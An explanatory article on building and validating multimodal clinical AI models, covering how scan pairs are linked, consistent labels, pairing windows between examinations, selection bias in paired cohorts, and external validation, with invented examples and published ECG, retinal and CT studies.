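# Paired Data, Consistent Labels and External Validation for Clinical AI That Reads Two Kinds of Scan

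## Models that read two kinds of scan, and what they need from data

A multimodal model in medicine is an AI model that uses two or more independently acquired modalities from the same patient to answer a question about that patient. A modality is a kind of examination that produces its own data, such as CT, MRI, ultrasound or an electrocardiogram. A model that reads a CT scan and an MRI scan of one liver is therefore multimodal, while one that reads two MRI sequences from a single session is not, because both sequences come from the same examination. Feng (2026), in *Clinical value claims in multimodal AI outpace supporting evidence*, makes this distinction, but usage varies. Schouten, Nicoletti and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the landscape of multimodal AI in medicine*, require data from different medical specialties, such as radiology and pathology, which would seem to exclude two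 scans from the same eye clinic. Even with this narrower definition, they found 3 papers from 2018 and 150 from 2024.

In most of these models, one neural network turns the first scan into a list of numbers that summarises it, another does the same for the second scan, and a final set of layers computes a probability from both lists, such as a 0.7 chance that the disease is present. About four in five of the papers that Schouten and colleagues reviewed combine their inputs at this middle stage, after summarising each input and before computing a result. During training, the software compares the computed probability with the known answer for each case and adjusts the networks slightly to reduce the error, repeating this across thousands of cases. Each complete training case therefore needs both scans and an answer, and a mistake in any of them directly affects the adjustment.

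### Two views of one retina

The retina is the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, and its centre, the macula, gives sharp vision. A retinal photograph, or colour fundus photograph, shows the retina face on through the pupil. Optical coherence tomography (OCT) uses light waves to make cross-section pictures. According to the American Academy of Ophthalmology's *What Is Optical Coherence Tomography?*, the scan takes five to ten minutes and lets a doctor see the retina's separate layers and measure their thickness.

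Diabetic macular edema shows why the difference matters. Fluid from damaged blood vessels collects in the macula and thickens it, but a flat photograph doesn't measure thickness directly. A grader has to infer edema from hard exudates (yellowish deposits left by leaking vessels), small haemorrhages, or microaneurysms (tiny bulges in the vessels). Early thickening without these signs can go unnoticed, as *External validation of cut-off points for foveal thickness* (2017) points out, whereas OCT measures it.

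A second scan helps only where it carries information that the first lacks. The photograph can still do this, because a wide-field camera covers retina far outside the macula, where a macular OCT scan does not reach, and bleeding there can change what a doctor does next. *A Survey of Multimodal Ophthalmic Diagnostics* (2025) reports that in age-related macular degeneration, another disease of the central retina, photographs alone miss much of the fluid under the retina, and OCT alone fails to assess the activity of abnormal vessels growing there. An ordinary photograph probably shows that activity only partly, since doctors also use angiography, a separate test that images the vessels themselves.

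Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *EyeMVP* that a patch of the photograph and the patch at the same position in the OCT image show different tissue. Neither a model nor a person checking the files can therefore simply match the two images point by point. The images are linked through the hospital's records, and the problems with data begin there.

### Three conditions for a usable case

A case is usable when both examinations come from the same patient and show the same state of the disease, and the label holds for both. A label is the answer attached to a case for training or testing, such as "macular edema present". For organs that come in pairs, both examinations must also show the same side. To match identity and timing, Deng and colleagues linked photographs to OCT scans by patient identifier, eye side and date, kept only pairs from the same eye on the same calendar day, and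 discarded cases where the eye sides conflicted.

Anna Berg, an invented patient with type 2 diabetes, has a swollen right macula and a healthy left one. Her clinic keeps photographs in one archive and OCT scans in another. An export from both archives drops the tag for left or right, and the linking script joins her left photograph to her right OCT scan. The patient number and date match, but the images show different eyes. In training, the model receives a photograph of a healthy macula, an OCT scan of a swollen one and the label "edema present", which wrongly teaches it to rely slightly less on photographs. A cruder error would join Anna's photograph to the scan of another patient with the same name.

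Suppose the link is right and both images show her right eye, but the photograph was taken on 3 March. A doctor treats the edema in April, and an OCT scan on 20 June, 109 days after the photograph, shows a flat macula. Each image is correct for its own date, but no single answer about edema is correct for both. An untreated eye can also change in the other direction, from healthy in March to swollen in June. In *STARD 2015*, a checklist for reports on diagnostic tests, Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues (2015) ask authors to state the time between the test under study and the examination that settles the diagnosis, and any treatment given in between. Each pair of model inputs needs a record of the same two facts.

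A photograph and an OCT scan of the same eye, taken on the same day, can still get conflicting labels. Krogh, Agledahl and colleagues (2026), in *Diabetic retinopathy screening in a high-latitude rural population of Northern Norway*, graded edema by the presence of hard exudates on photographs and by retinal thickening on OCT, and these rules do disagree in real patients. If Anna's right macula is thick but has no hard exudates, her photograph is labeled "no edema" and her OCT scan "edema present", even though neither grader has made a mistake.

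None of these faults triggers an error message. The training software accepts Anna's file because it holds two images and an answer, like every other file. The faults also add up. Suppose, for illustration, that 2% of candidate cases have a wrong link, 10% changed between the scans, and 8% have a label that fits only one scan. If the faults occur independently, 0.98 × 0.90 × 0.92, or about 81%, of the cases are sound, and about 190 in every 1,000 have at least one fault.

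### Terms for truth, accuracy and agreement

Scoring a model requires a reference standard, which is the best available determination of the patient's true condition. If a nurse labels 200 eyes from photographs and 15 of those labels are wrong, comparing the labels with the reference standard reveals the 15 errors. The reference standard itself can contain errors, and Bossuyt and colleagues reserve the term "gold standard" for one that has none. Researchers also choose different reference standards. *External validation of cut-off points for foveal thickness* gives the reference method for diabetic macular edema as a stereoscopic examination through a magnifying lens, while Krogh and colleagues scored photographs against OCT.

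The table shows an invented test on 200 eyes, of which 50 have edema by the reference standard.

| | Edema | No edema |
|---|---|---|
| Model flags the eye | 40 | 15 |
| Model does not flag the eye | 10 | 135 |

Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that the model flags, here 40 of 50, or 80%. Specificity is the share of healthy cases that it does not flag, here 135 of 150, or 90%. Both depend on the predicted risk at which the clinic flags an eye. Lowering this cut-off can raise sensitivity but reduce specificity.

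The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) does not depend on a cut-off. It is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random patient with the condition than to a random patient without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The 50 diseased and 150 healthy eyes form 7,500 pairs of one diseased and one healthy eye. If the diseased eye has the higher score in 6,750 of them, the AUROC is 0.90.

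Calibration is agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. If a model gives 100 eyes a risk of 20% each, about 20 of them should turn out to have edema; if 40 do, the model is badly calibrated at that level, whatever its AUROC. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, show that calibration can worsen greatly without changing the AUROC, using a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. If every estimated risk is divided by 100, the AUROC does not change, because the patients stay in the same order. But a woman whose estimated risk was 80% now has an estimated risk of 0.8%, far below the 10% threshold often used for more extensive surgery.

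Kappa applies to labels. It measures agreement between two sets of labels beyond what chance would give, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $P_o$ is the share of cases on which two readers agree, and $P_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each says yes. If two readers grade 100 eyes, agree on 90, and each find edema in 10, chance agreement is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. If each reader had instead found edema in 50 eyes, chance agreement would be 0.50, and the same 90 agreements would give a kappa of 0.80. McHugh, in a 2012 tutorial on agreement between raters, cites a laboratory comparison with 94.2% agreement and a kappa of only 0.555, and advises calculating both figures. This is good advice for an uncommon disease, because two readers can agree on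 nearly every case just by saying no.

### Where the test patients come from

Internal validation tests a model on held-out patients from the same source as the training patients. With 1,000 patients, a team might train on 700 and test on 300, keeping both eyes of each patient in the same group. This mainly helps to expose overfitting, which happens when a model fits quirks of its training data that do not recur in new patients. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024) advise against a random split in most cases, because it turns a small data set into two smaller ones. They prefer methods such as bootstrapping, which rebuilds the model on many random resamples of the full data to measure how much its apparent performance overstates its performance on new patients. They acknowledge that these methods may take too much computing for deep-learning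 models, in which case a split remains an option if both groups are very large.

Temporal validation tests a model on later patients at the same site, such as patients from 2024 for a model trained on data from 2020 to 2023. It can catch drift. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that predicted death after heart surgery between 2001 and 2011. By the end of that period, its average predicted risk was 7.6%, but 2.8% of patients died. Its AUROC did not decline steadily over those years, so a team monitoring only AUROC would have missed the problem.

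External validation tests a finished, unchanged model on patients from a site, population or setting that played no part in its development. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues count temporal validation as one form of it. Feng records temporal and external validation separately, which is better for a model with two inputs because next year's patients at the same hospital will mostly be scanned on the same two machines and have their scans labelled by the same rules. Feng estimates that only about a fifth of recent studies tested the advantage of their multimodal model externally by this stricter definition.

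A model can do well on held-out patients and badly elsewhere for several reasons, the simplest being that the patients differ. A specialist clinic sees many eyes that are obviously diseased and many that are obviously not. A screening service may see a narrower range, and AUROC drops when patients are more alike because they are harder to rank. Calibration tends to get worse by more. If a quarter of the training patients had edema but only a tenth of the new ones do, the predicted risks can be too high on average even if the model still ranks patients well.

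Equipment and routine are harder to spot as a cause. Van Calster and colleagues describe a deep-learning model for hip fracture with an AUROC of 0.78 on held-out X-rays from its own source. The AUROC fell to 0.67 when researchers compared fractures with non-fractures in patients of similar age, sex, build, recent falls and pain. It fell to 0.52, barely better than chance, when they also matched the cases on hospital details, including the scanner and the urgency of the order. Much of the model's apparent skill seems to have come from the circumstances of the X-ray, which a held-out set from the same source shares. *Deceptive bias measurement in deep learning* (2026) reports a related fault in three networks that distinguished two types of lung cancer. The networks picked up traces of the contributing centre and returned whichever diagnosis that centre had supplied in training.

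A model with two inputs can pick up a shortcut of this kind from either one. Suppose Anna's hospital sends patients with suspected edema to a newer OCT machine and everyone else to an older one. The look of the newer machine's images then predicts edema in both the training and held-out patients, but it can't do so at a hospital with only one machine.

Faulty labels also go undetected in an internal test. If the exudate rule labelled Anna's swollen eye "no edema", the same rule labelled the held-out patients, so a model that reproduces the rule scores well. Another hospital that uses OCT as its reference standard will count those answers as misses. The labels then cause part of the fall in performance, and retraining on more cases with the same labels would not fix that part.

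These dependencies set the order of the work. The team starts with the paired cohort, the patients who have both kinds of scan for the same episode of disease, and the pairing window, the longest gap allowed between the two scans in a pair. Labels come next. Each kind of scan usually has its own annotation scheme, the rules readers use to turn what they see into labels, and a table called a label crosswalk maps one scheme onto the other. The team then trains the model, often with many patients who have a missing modality, meaning they lack an input the model was built to use. External validation at other hospitals has to wait until the model is finished. The team must interpret those results before handing the tool to a new site, which then runs a local validation on its own patients before relying on it.

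## Finding patients who had both examinations

A hospital can hold hundreds of thousands of scans of each kind and still have few patients with a usable pair. Most of this shortage comes from ordinary medical practice, so searching the archives harder won't fix it. The rest comes from how hospitals store and release data, and a team can sometimes recover those pairs.

### Why pairs are scarce

Doctors usually order a second scan only when they expect it to change what they do next. Suppose Anna Berg's clinic photographs the eyes of every patient with diabetes once a year, but orders OCT only when the photograph or the patient's eyesight suggests edema. A patient with clear photographs and good sight has no OCT scan, so a researcher has only one of the two examinations for that patient, even though the clinic did everything right.

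Doctors are more selective about ordering expensive examinations. An electrocardiogram (ECG), which records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin, is cheap and widely available. For the echocardiogram, an ultrasound examination of the beating heart, *Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiographic screening for left ventricular systolic dysfunction* (Huang, Hsu and colleagues, 2023) lists cost, portability and dependence on the operator as limits on its use for screening. In dementia research, *Multi-modal deep learning and explainable AI for predicting multiple dementia-related neuropathologies* (Chattopadhyay, Kush and colleagues, 2026) describes positron emission tomography (PET), which images a radioactive tracer in the body, as invasive, expensive and not widely available.

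CT and PET also expose patients to ionising radiation, so a team needs a strong reason to scan people just to complete its pairs. MRI, ultrasound and OCT don't, but they still take up machines and staff. *Precision Medicine with AI* (2025), the US National Institutes of Health's summary of its workshop, reports that some participants objected to paying patients for their data because payment could encourage people to seek care they don't need.

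Even when a patient has had both examinations, the results are often stored in separate systems. At Chang Gung Memorial Hospital in Taiwan, a dedicated ECG system held the tracings and the general health information system held the echocardiogram measurements. Huang and colleagues, who worked there, could join the two through unique patient identifiers. Separate organisations often have no identifier in common, but they can use tokenisation, in which each organisation uses the same method to turn details such as names and birth dates into a scrambled code, so one person gets the same code in both places. According to participants in the NIH workshop, only well-resourced organisations can afford such tools, and procedures for sharing data work better within institutions than across them. A patient whose optician took the photograph and whose hospital took the OCT scan is therefore easy to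 miss.

De-identification, the removal of details that could reveal who a patient is, can break the links between a patient's records. Suppose Anna has a photograph on 3 March and an OCT scan on 5 March, and two departments release the images separately. One department gives her the code A17 and moves her dates forward by 40 days, while the other gives her the code K52 and moves her dates back by 200 days. Nobody outside the hospital can now tell that the images show the same eye two days apart. If one team links the records first, then applies the same code and date shift to all of them, the two-day gap remains. Huang and colleagues linked the records before researchers received them with encrypted identifiers.

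MIMIC, a public database from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, also has shifted dates. According to *Dataset Structure*, a guide to its ECG files, only relative timing is usable, but that is enough to link a patient's records. PhysioNet's *MIMIC-IV-ECG-Ext-ICD* attached diagnoses to the ECGs by comparing each recording time with the same patient's admission and discharge times. This works only if all of a patient's dates are shifted by the same amount.

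Some recordings still have no matching hospital stay. PhysioNet's *MIMIC-IV-ECG* contains about 800,000 ECGs from nearly 160,000 patients. About 55% of the recordings overlap a hospital admission and 25% overlap an emergency department visit. Tölle, Scharaf and colleagues (2025), in *Arbitrary Data as Images*, describe the remaining 20% as having no link to the main database. That is slightly misleading, because PhysioNet did match the patients, but these recordings fall outside any recorded stay. Their share is above 20% if some ECGs overlap both an admission and an emergency visit. Each of these ECGs has a patient and a date, but no diagnosis from a stay to use as its label.

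### How much a cohort shrinks

Huang and colleagues built a model to detect a weak heartbeat, in which the main pumping chamber ejects less than 40% of its blood, from the ECG alone. The labels came from echocardiograms, so they still needed patients who had both examinations, as they would for a model that reads both. Of 1,684,298 adults with an ECG, 380,675 (23%) had an echocardiogram within two weeks of it. Nearly 1.2 million had no echocardiogram on record and about 84,000 had one only later, so a longer pairing window could have recovered only a small fraction of the excluded patients.

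A larger share of records was excluded in intensive care. Tölle and colleagues built a model that predicts death in hospital from the first 48 hours of a stay, using routine measurements, drugs, a chest X-ray and an ECG. MIMIC contains 73,181 intensive care stays. Only 6,798 of them, about 9%, had both the measurements and an X-ray and met the other criteria. Of those, 3,840 also had an ECG, which is 5% of the original stays.

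Some of the lost stays did have an X-ray. The team excluded stays shorter than 48 hours, and the public X-ray files cover only 2011 to 2016, while the stays run from 2008 to 2019. A patient admitted in 2018 may well have had an X-ray that isn't in the release. Comparing the date ranges of two archives before linking them takes a few minutes and shows how much of the loss comes from mismatched dates.

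A team also needs a second paired cohort, from elsewhere, to test the finished model. Huang and colleagues found one with 91,425 adults at another Taiwanese hospital, because ECGs and echocardiograms are both common. For rarer combinations of examinations, there may be no second cohort. Chattopadhyay and colleagues trained models to predict six kinds of brain pathology from MRI, using autopsy findings as the labels. Their 950 participants came from a consortium of more than 40 US research centres, and they knew of no other public dataset that combined MRI and autopsy findings on the scale they needed. They also considered other types of MRI, but not every participant had them, so the final models used only the most common type.

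Zadeh Shirazi and Gomez (2026), in *Deep Learning‐Based Multimodal Fusion of Whole‐Slide Images and RNA Sequencing*, had the same difficulty with glioblastoma, an aggressive brain cancer. They used data from 155 patients in The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a US collection of tumour samples and molecular data. Each patient had microscope slides of the tumour and a measurement of which genes were active in it. The software sorted the patients into two groups with median survival of 454 and 138 days, but the group with shorter survival contained only eight people. After adjustment for age, that group's risk of death was about twice as high (95% confidence interval 1.04 to 4.46 times). The researchers had no second cohort, which could show whether those eight patients represent a real type of the disease or a chance finding. They explain that cohorts with slides, gene activity and survival data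 for the same patients are uncommon.

### Public datasets with both scans

Public data could fill some of these gaps. However, *Project Imaging-X* (Tang, Deng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 1,000 open medical imaging datasets released between 2000 and 2025, concluded that most are unimodal. The survey also counts scans combined with reports, genetic data or records over time as multimodal, so only some of the remaining datasets have two kinds of scan from the same patients.

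Pooling datasets provides more scans but doesn't create pairs, because both scans in a pair must come from the same person. As a demonstration, Tang and colleagues assembled 57 datasets with more than 2.1 million images: ten of CT, five of MRI and 42 of retinal photographs. A collection like this can train a model to read each kind of scan, but its catalogue doesn't reliably identify pairs. The "secondary modality" field records variants within one modality, such as two MRI sequences. The patient identifier is optional, and without it a researcher can't tell whether the same person appears more than once.

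A dataset's total size can also overstate how many patients had both examinations. *OncoTriad-QA* (Munir, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 9,281 TCGA patients from 32 cancer cohorts. It links CT or MRI scans, microscope slides and genetic data, but some patients lack one or more of these. Because coverage varies, it offers separate tests for radiology alone and pathology alone. A developer who needs both a scan and a slide has to count the patients who have both. The benchmark also reorganises existing records, so it doesn't add new patients with both examinations.

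TCGA and the brain autopsy data are available to researchers, so Tölle and colleagues go too far in calling MIMIC the only public source of multimodal patient data. MIMIC comes from a single medical centre, so a team that trains on it has to find its external test patients elsewhere.

Newer efforts aim to make existing data easier to combine. In March 2025 the NIH held a workshop for PRIMED-AI, a programme on integrating imaging with other patient data. Participants asked for incentives to share data and for cheaper ways to build federated datasets, in which each hospital keeps its own records and researchers analyse them together. They pointed to the Medical Imaging and Data Resource Center, a shared US archive that sets aside 20% of the data it receives to test models from outside developers. PhysioNet withheld about 5% of the available ECGs for a hidden test set. Holding data back leaves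 less for training, but with paired data this is probably worthwhile, because a developer who has trained on every public pair may have nothing left for an independent test.

### Who ends up in the paired group

Patients who had both scans are rarely a random sample of those who had the first, because doctors had reasons for ordering the second. This makes a small paired cohort a more serious problem. The figures from Huang and colleagues show how much the two groups can differ. The first column describes a randomly chosen half of their paired patients.

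| | Echocardiogram within two weeks | Echocardiogram only later | No echocardiogram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 190,316 | 83,787 | 1,194,982 |
| Mean age | 63.7 | 57.1 | 50.6 |
| High blood pressure | 53.6% | 49.9% | 19.6% |
| Coronary artery disease | 21.6% | 14.3% | 1.7% |
| Weak heartbeat (below 40%) | 4.3% | 1.1% | Unknown |
| Died within one year | 13.1% | 3.3% | 4.1% |

The paired patients were 13 years older on average than those without an echocardiogram and about three times as likely to die within a year. The death rate in the middle column is low partly because those patients had to live long enough to have the later scan.

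These differences matter because the model is meant for screening, and the people a screening programme would reach probably resemble those in the third column more than those in the first. Among the paired patients, the model had a sensitivity of 91% and a specificity of 86%, and 22% of the patients it flagged had a weak heartbeat. If sensitivity and specificity stayed the same but only 1.1% of patients had the condition, as in the middle column, about 7% of flagged patients would have it.

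Sensitivity and specificity can also change. Suppose Anna's clinic has photographed 10,000 patients, and 1,000 of them also have a usable OCT scan. Doctors ordered OCT mostly for patients with visible signs, so the paired group contains many obvious cases of edema and many healthy eyes that looked suspicious. The table compares a two-input model's results in that group with the results it would have if everyone had both scans. A real clinic would know only the first two columns.

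| | Paired, edema | Paired, no edema | Everyone, edema | Everyone, no edema |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model flags the patient | 270 | 140 | 450 | 575 |
| Model does not flag the patient | 30 | 560 | 150 | 8,825 |

In the paired group, 30% of patients have edema and the model detects 270 of 300 cases, a sensitivity of 90%. Among all 10,000 patients, 6% have edema and the model detects 450 of 600 cases, or 75%, because the cases that doctors didn't send for OCT are milder. Specificity rises from 80% to 94% because most people outside the paired group have eyes that look clearly healthy. The share of flagged patients who have edema falls from 66% to 44%.

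Correcting only for prevalence would not fix the estimate. If the clinic kept the paired group's sensitivity and specificity and changed only the prevalence to 6%, it would expect 22% of flagged patients to have edema, half the true figure. It would also expect the model to miss 60 cases among the 10,000 patients, but the model would actually miss 150.

The paired group isn't always the sicker one. Munir and colleagues note that their cancer cohorts lean towards tumours that surgeons could remove and patients who had not yet been treated. Patients whose cancer had spread too far for surgery are less likely to appear. In other clinics, doctors order the second scan because the first was hard to interpret, which fills the paired group with difficult cases. A model that reads only the first scan will then do unusually badly on this group, and adding the second scan will seem to help more than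 it would for patients in general.

A team short of healthy pairs may recruit volunteers, but they can differ from the patients in age as well as health. Participants in the NIH workshop described a model for detecting COVID-19 in lung images. Most of the infected lungs in the images belonged to adults and most of the healthy lungs to children, so the model confused age with infection. A model for diabetic patients in their sixties could make the same error if its images of healthy eyes came from student volunteers.

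External validation may not reveal any of this. Huang and colleagues selected patients at the second hospital by the same criteria, and the AUROC was 0.95 at both hospitals. That is good evidence that the model works on another make of ECG machine and on other patients whose doctors order an echocardiogram, but much weaker evidence that it works on everyone else. To learn about those patients, the team linked its records to Taiwan's national death registry and compared death rates between patients the model flagged and those it did not, including patients who never had an echocardiogram. A higher death rate among flagged patients would suggest that the model detects something real, but the missing sensitivity can't be calculated from it.

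Selection does little harm when the tool will be used on the same kind of patient. If a clinic runs the model only after a doctor has ordered OCT for the usual reasons, the paired group is the right group to test. The 90% sensitivity in the example would be correct for that use, but wrong for a screening programme that scans everyone.

### Building and reporting the cohort

The team should first write an eligibility rule and fix it before seeing any model results. The rule specifies the intended patients, the dates, the two examinations, the pairing window and the grounds for exclusion. It must also specify which pair to use when a patient has several. Huang and colleagues, whose patients had on average about three ECGs each, took the earliest pair with the shortest gap. Without a rule, a team could try several choices and keep the one with the best score.

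The next step is to apply the conditions one at a time and count the patients who remain. Counting images or hospital stays instead can make a cohort look larger than it is. In the intensive care study, for example, the 6,798 stays came from 6,125 patients. An invented count for Anna's clinic might look like this.

| Condition | Patients removed | Patients left |
|---|---|---|
| Has diabetes and a retinal photograph | – | 10,000 |
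| Has any OCT scan on record | 7,900 | 2,100 |
| Identifiers match in both archives | 150 | 1,950 |
| Both scans show the same eye | 150 | 1,800 |
| Gap is within the pairing window | 650 | 1,150 |
| No treatment between the scans | 60 | 1,090 |
| Both images are readable | 90 | 1,000 |

The team may be able to recover the 150 patients with mismatched identifiers by checking names and birth dates inside the hospital, but it would have to scan the 7,900 who never had OCT to include them. The team should report the order in which it applied the conditions, because a patient who fails two of them is counted only under the first. If it had checked image quality first, the count for that condition would probably be much larger.

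The team then compares the paired patients with the unpaired ones on everything the records hold for both, such as age, sex, other illnesses, findings on the first scan and later outcomes. Significance tests are a poor guide in a very large cohort, because even trivial differences are significant. Dividing the difference by the standard deviation is more informative. For age in the Taiwanese data, this gives 13.1 / 16.2, or 0.81, and researchers often treat anything above 0.1 as worth attention. Comparing the training, validation and test sets with each other does not show how paired patients differ from unpaired ones. Huang and colleagues report no significant differences between their three sets, but all three are random samples of the paired patients, so their similarity shows only that the random split worked.

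If the groups differ and the tool is meant for everyone, the most direct remedy is to give the second scan to a random sample of unpaired patients. For Anna's clinic, 300 extra OCT scans at five to ten minutes each would take 25 to 50 hours. About ten of those patients would have edema, which is enough to show that edema is far rarer outside the paired group (around 3% instead of 30%) but too few to measure sensitivity. If the model found six of the ten, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 26% to 88%. A team that can't do more scans can give extra weight to the paired patients who most resemble the unpaired ones, but this works only if the records show why doctors ordered the second scan. Otherwise, the team should limit its claims to patients who would normally have both scans.

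The published report should show the counts in a flow chart, with the comparison of paired and unpaired patients beside it. A flow chart is also on the STARD checklist for diagnostic studies. Each hospital that supplies test patients should produce the same chart. If Anna's clinic orders OCT for 21% of its patients and the second hospital orders it for 60%, the two paired groups will contain different kinds of patients even though both teams applied the same rule.

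## Choosing how far apart in time the two examinations may be

In the count for Anna Berg's clinic, the pairing window removed 650 of the 1,800 same-eye pairs. A longer window would keep some of those pairs, but it would also include more pairs whose two scans show different states of the disease.

### What happens in the gap

Treatment or the disease itself can change an eye between two scans, as in Anna's case, but the reason for the second scan also matters. Suppose a patient at Anna's clinic has a photograph taken in March, then phones in May because straight lines have started to look bent, and the doctor orders OCT that afternoon. A change in the eye prompted the scan, so it is a poor guide to what the March photograph showed. A routine scan booked months ahead is not prompted by such a change.

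Diseases also progress at different speeds. In *Multi-center retrospective cohort study applying deep learning to electrocardiograms*, Vaid, Argulian and colleagues (2023) trained models to detect two heart valve problems from an ECG, using labels from echocardiograms done within seven days before or after the ECG. Aortic stenosis, a narrowed valve, usually takes months or years to become severe, but mitral regurgitation, a backward leak, can become severe suddenly. At a hospital outside the training data, the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.86 for aortic stenosis and from 0.88 to 0.81 for mitral regurgitation. The researchers suggest that sudden leaks, which give the heart muscle no time to adapt, may explain part of the larger drop, but they did not test this.

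### Estimating how many pairs have changed

The simplest model assumes a constant rate of change, so that a patient who is stable today is as likely to change tomorrow as on any later day. If the rate is λ per day, the chance that the state has changed after Δ days is:

$$P(\text{changed}) = 1 - e^{-\lambda\Delta}$$

If 10% of patients change within 90 days, λ is −ln(0.9)/90, or about 0.00117 per day. The formula then gives 0.8% after 7 days, 3.5% after 30 and 19% after 180.

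The assumption of a constant rate of change is often false. Treatment tends to start soon after the first scan, so many changes come early. A stroke changes the brain quickly in the first hours and more slowly afterwards. Patients with the same diagnosis also differ, and this alone can make the estimate wrong. In the right-hand column below, nine patients in ten never change, and the tenth changes at a rate of 0.05 per day, or about a 50% chance of a change within two weeks.

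| Gap | Changed, if all patients share one rate | Changed, if one patient in ten is unstable |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 0.8% | 3.0% |
| 30 days | 3.5% | 7.8% |
| 90 days | 10.0% | 9.9% |
| 180 days | 19.0% | 10.0% |

A team that had measured change only at 90 days could not tell these two clinics apart. But in the second clinic, pairs 7 days apart have almost four times the error that the formula predicts, and pairs 180 days apart have hardly more error than pairs 90 days apart.

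### More pairs against more errors

Suppose the constant rate holds at Anna's clinic, and the clinic's earlier count used a 90-day window. The next table shows the results with other windows. It estimates the number of changed pairs from the middle of each band, such as 60 days for pairs 31 to 90 days apart.

The last column is for a model that reads only the photograph, with labels taken from the OCT scan. Its true sensitivity and specificity are both 90%, 30% of the patients have edema, and healthy and swollen eyes are equally likely to change.

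| Window | Pairs | Changed pairs | Share changed | Measured sensitivity (95% margin) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 700 | 3 | 0.4% | 89.2% (± 4.2) |
| 30 days | 900 | 7 | 0.8% | 88.5% (± 3.8) |
| 90 days | 1,150 | 24 | 2.1% | 86.2% (± 3.6) |
| 180 days | 1,450 | 68 | 4.7% | 81.8% (± 3.5) |

Extending the limit from 90 to 180 days adds 300 pairs, of which about 44 (15%) have changed. The overall share of 4.7% understates the rate among these added pairs. The margin of error barely shrinks, but the same model's measured sensitivity drops by more than four points.

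These errors usually do less harm in training than in testing, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel over thousands of cases. A team can therefore train on a wider window than it tests on. Vaid and colleagues similarly trained on every ECG within seven days of an echocardiogram but tested only on the nearest one.

When the model reads both scans and the label comes from the OCT scan, a long gap leaves only the photograph out of date. The OCT scan still matches the label, so in training the model learns to rely less on photographs. In testing, the old photograph seems to add less than a same-day photograph would.

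### Windows in published datasets

The strictest common choice is the same calendar day. *CardioCLIP* (Shibata, Nishimori and colleagues, 2026) used it for 24,135 pairs of ECGs and chest X-rays from 9,458 heart patients at Kobe University Hospital in Japan. The labels for heart function came from the nearest echocardiogram within 14 days before or after, but the median gap was zero days, so the permitted window can be much wider than the typical gap. For detecting a weak heartbeat, defined as an ejection fraction (the share of blood pumped out per beat) below 50%, the AUROC was 0.82 with either input alone and 0.87 with the ECG followed by the X-ray.

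Some datasets deliberately separate the examinations in time. Saporta, Puli and colleagues (2024), in *Contrasting with Symile*, built Symile-MIMIC to test whether early tests could predict a later X-ray. Each of its 11,622 hospital admissions has an ECG and blood tests from the first 24 hours and a chest X-ray from 24 to 72 hours after admission. Given the ECG and blood tests, their model picked the right X-ray from ten candidates 43.5% of the time, against 10% by guessing. The data allow a fair test of prediction but are much less suitable for a tool that reads an ECG and X-ray as a single snapshot, because a patient who arrives with fluid in the lungs may lose most of it during two days of treatment.

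A dataset on cardiomegaly, or an enlarged heart, allows a much longer gap. Following a method from Duvieusart and colleagues, *Barttender* (Singla, Isaac and Patel, 2024) linked each intensive care stay to the nearest X-ray from 365 days before admission to 90 days after discharge. This gave 2,667 cases, each with an X-ray and measurements such as blood tests and vital signs. Heart size may be stable enough to justify part of that window, but blood glucose isn't. Adding the measurements to the X-ray raised the AUROC only from 0.84 to 0.86. This may be because doctors usually diagnose an enlarged heart from the image, as the paper points out. Mismatched dates could also have made the measurements less useful, and the results don't show how much each factor contributed.

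The window has to be much shorter for a quantity that changes within hours. *Lactate–right ventricular discordance patterns and mortality in critical illness* describes a cohort in which echocardiograms were paired with measurements of blood lactate, a marker of poor oxygen supply, only if the two were taken within six hours of each other.

### The CT–LVEF study

Raikhelkar, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *An artificial intelligence model to detect abnormal ejection fraction*, paired each chest CT with an echocardiogram done up to six months before or after it, and reported accuracy by the length of the gap. Their model, CT–LVEF, uses only the CT, which a doctor ordered for some other reason, such as a cough, to estimate whether the ejection fraction is below 50%. The echocardiogram supplies the label.

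The team found 31,576 eligible patients at two New York hospitals between July 2005 and August 2023. After linking and filtering, 19,410 patients with 34,058 pairs remained. Columbia supplied 25,948 pairs for development. The team held back 5,174 of these for testing, with no patient in more than one group. Weill Cornell supplied the other 8,110 pairs as an external test set. The ejection fraction was abnormal in about 16% of pairs at Columbia and 17% at Weill Cornell.

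The AUROC was 0.786 on the held-back Columbia pairs and 0.762 at Weill Cornell. On later patients, it fell to 0.742 on 1,411 Columbia pairs from August to December 2023 and to 0.735 on 817 Weill Cornell pairs from August 2023 to July 2024. These later sets consist of existing records from consecutive patients, although the paper sometimes calls them prospective, and the researchers say they still plan a prospective study. Longer gaps between the two examinations probably don't explain the drop, because the median gap rose only from 13 to 17 days at Columbia and fell from 24 to 23 at Weill Cornell.

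Two smaller tests are less informative than they look. The model made 13 errors on 90 Columbia scans, while two radiologists made 37 and 18. But if 16% of those scans were abnormal, calling every scan normal would have produced about 14 errors. The team also ran the model on 627 patients without requiring an echocardiogram. The model flagged 23, and medical records confirmed an abnormal ejection fraction in 18. The team reports no such check for the other 604, so the number of missed cases is unknown.

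The next table gives the results by gap. Each row includes the pairs in the rows above it.

| Largest gap | Columbia, share of pairs | Columbia, AUROC | Weill Cornell, share of pairs | Weill Cornell, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 20.7% | 0.800 | 12.5% | 0.782 |
| 1 week | 42.1% | 0.788 | 32.0% | 0.769 |
| 1 month | 62.4% | 0.794 | 53.7% | 0.788 |
| 6 months | 100% | 0.786 | 100% | 0.762 |

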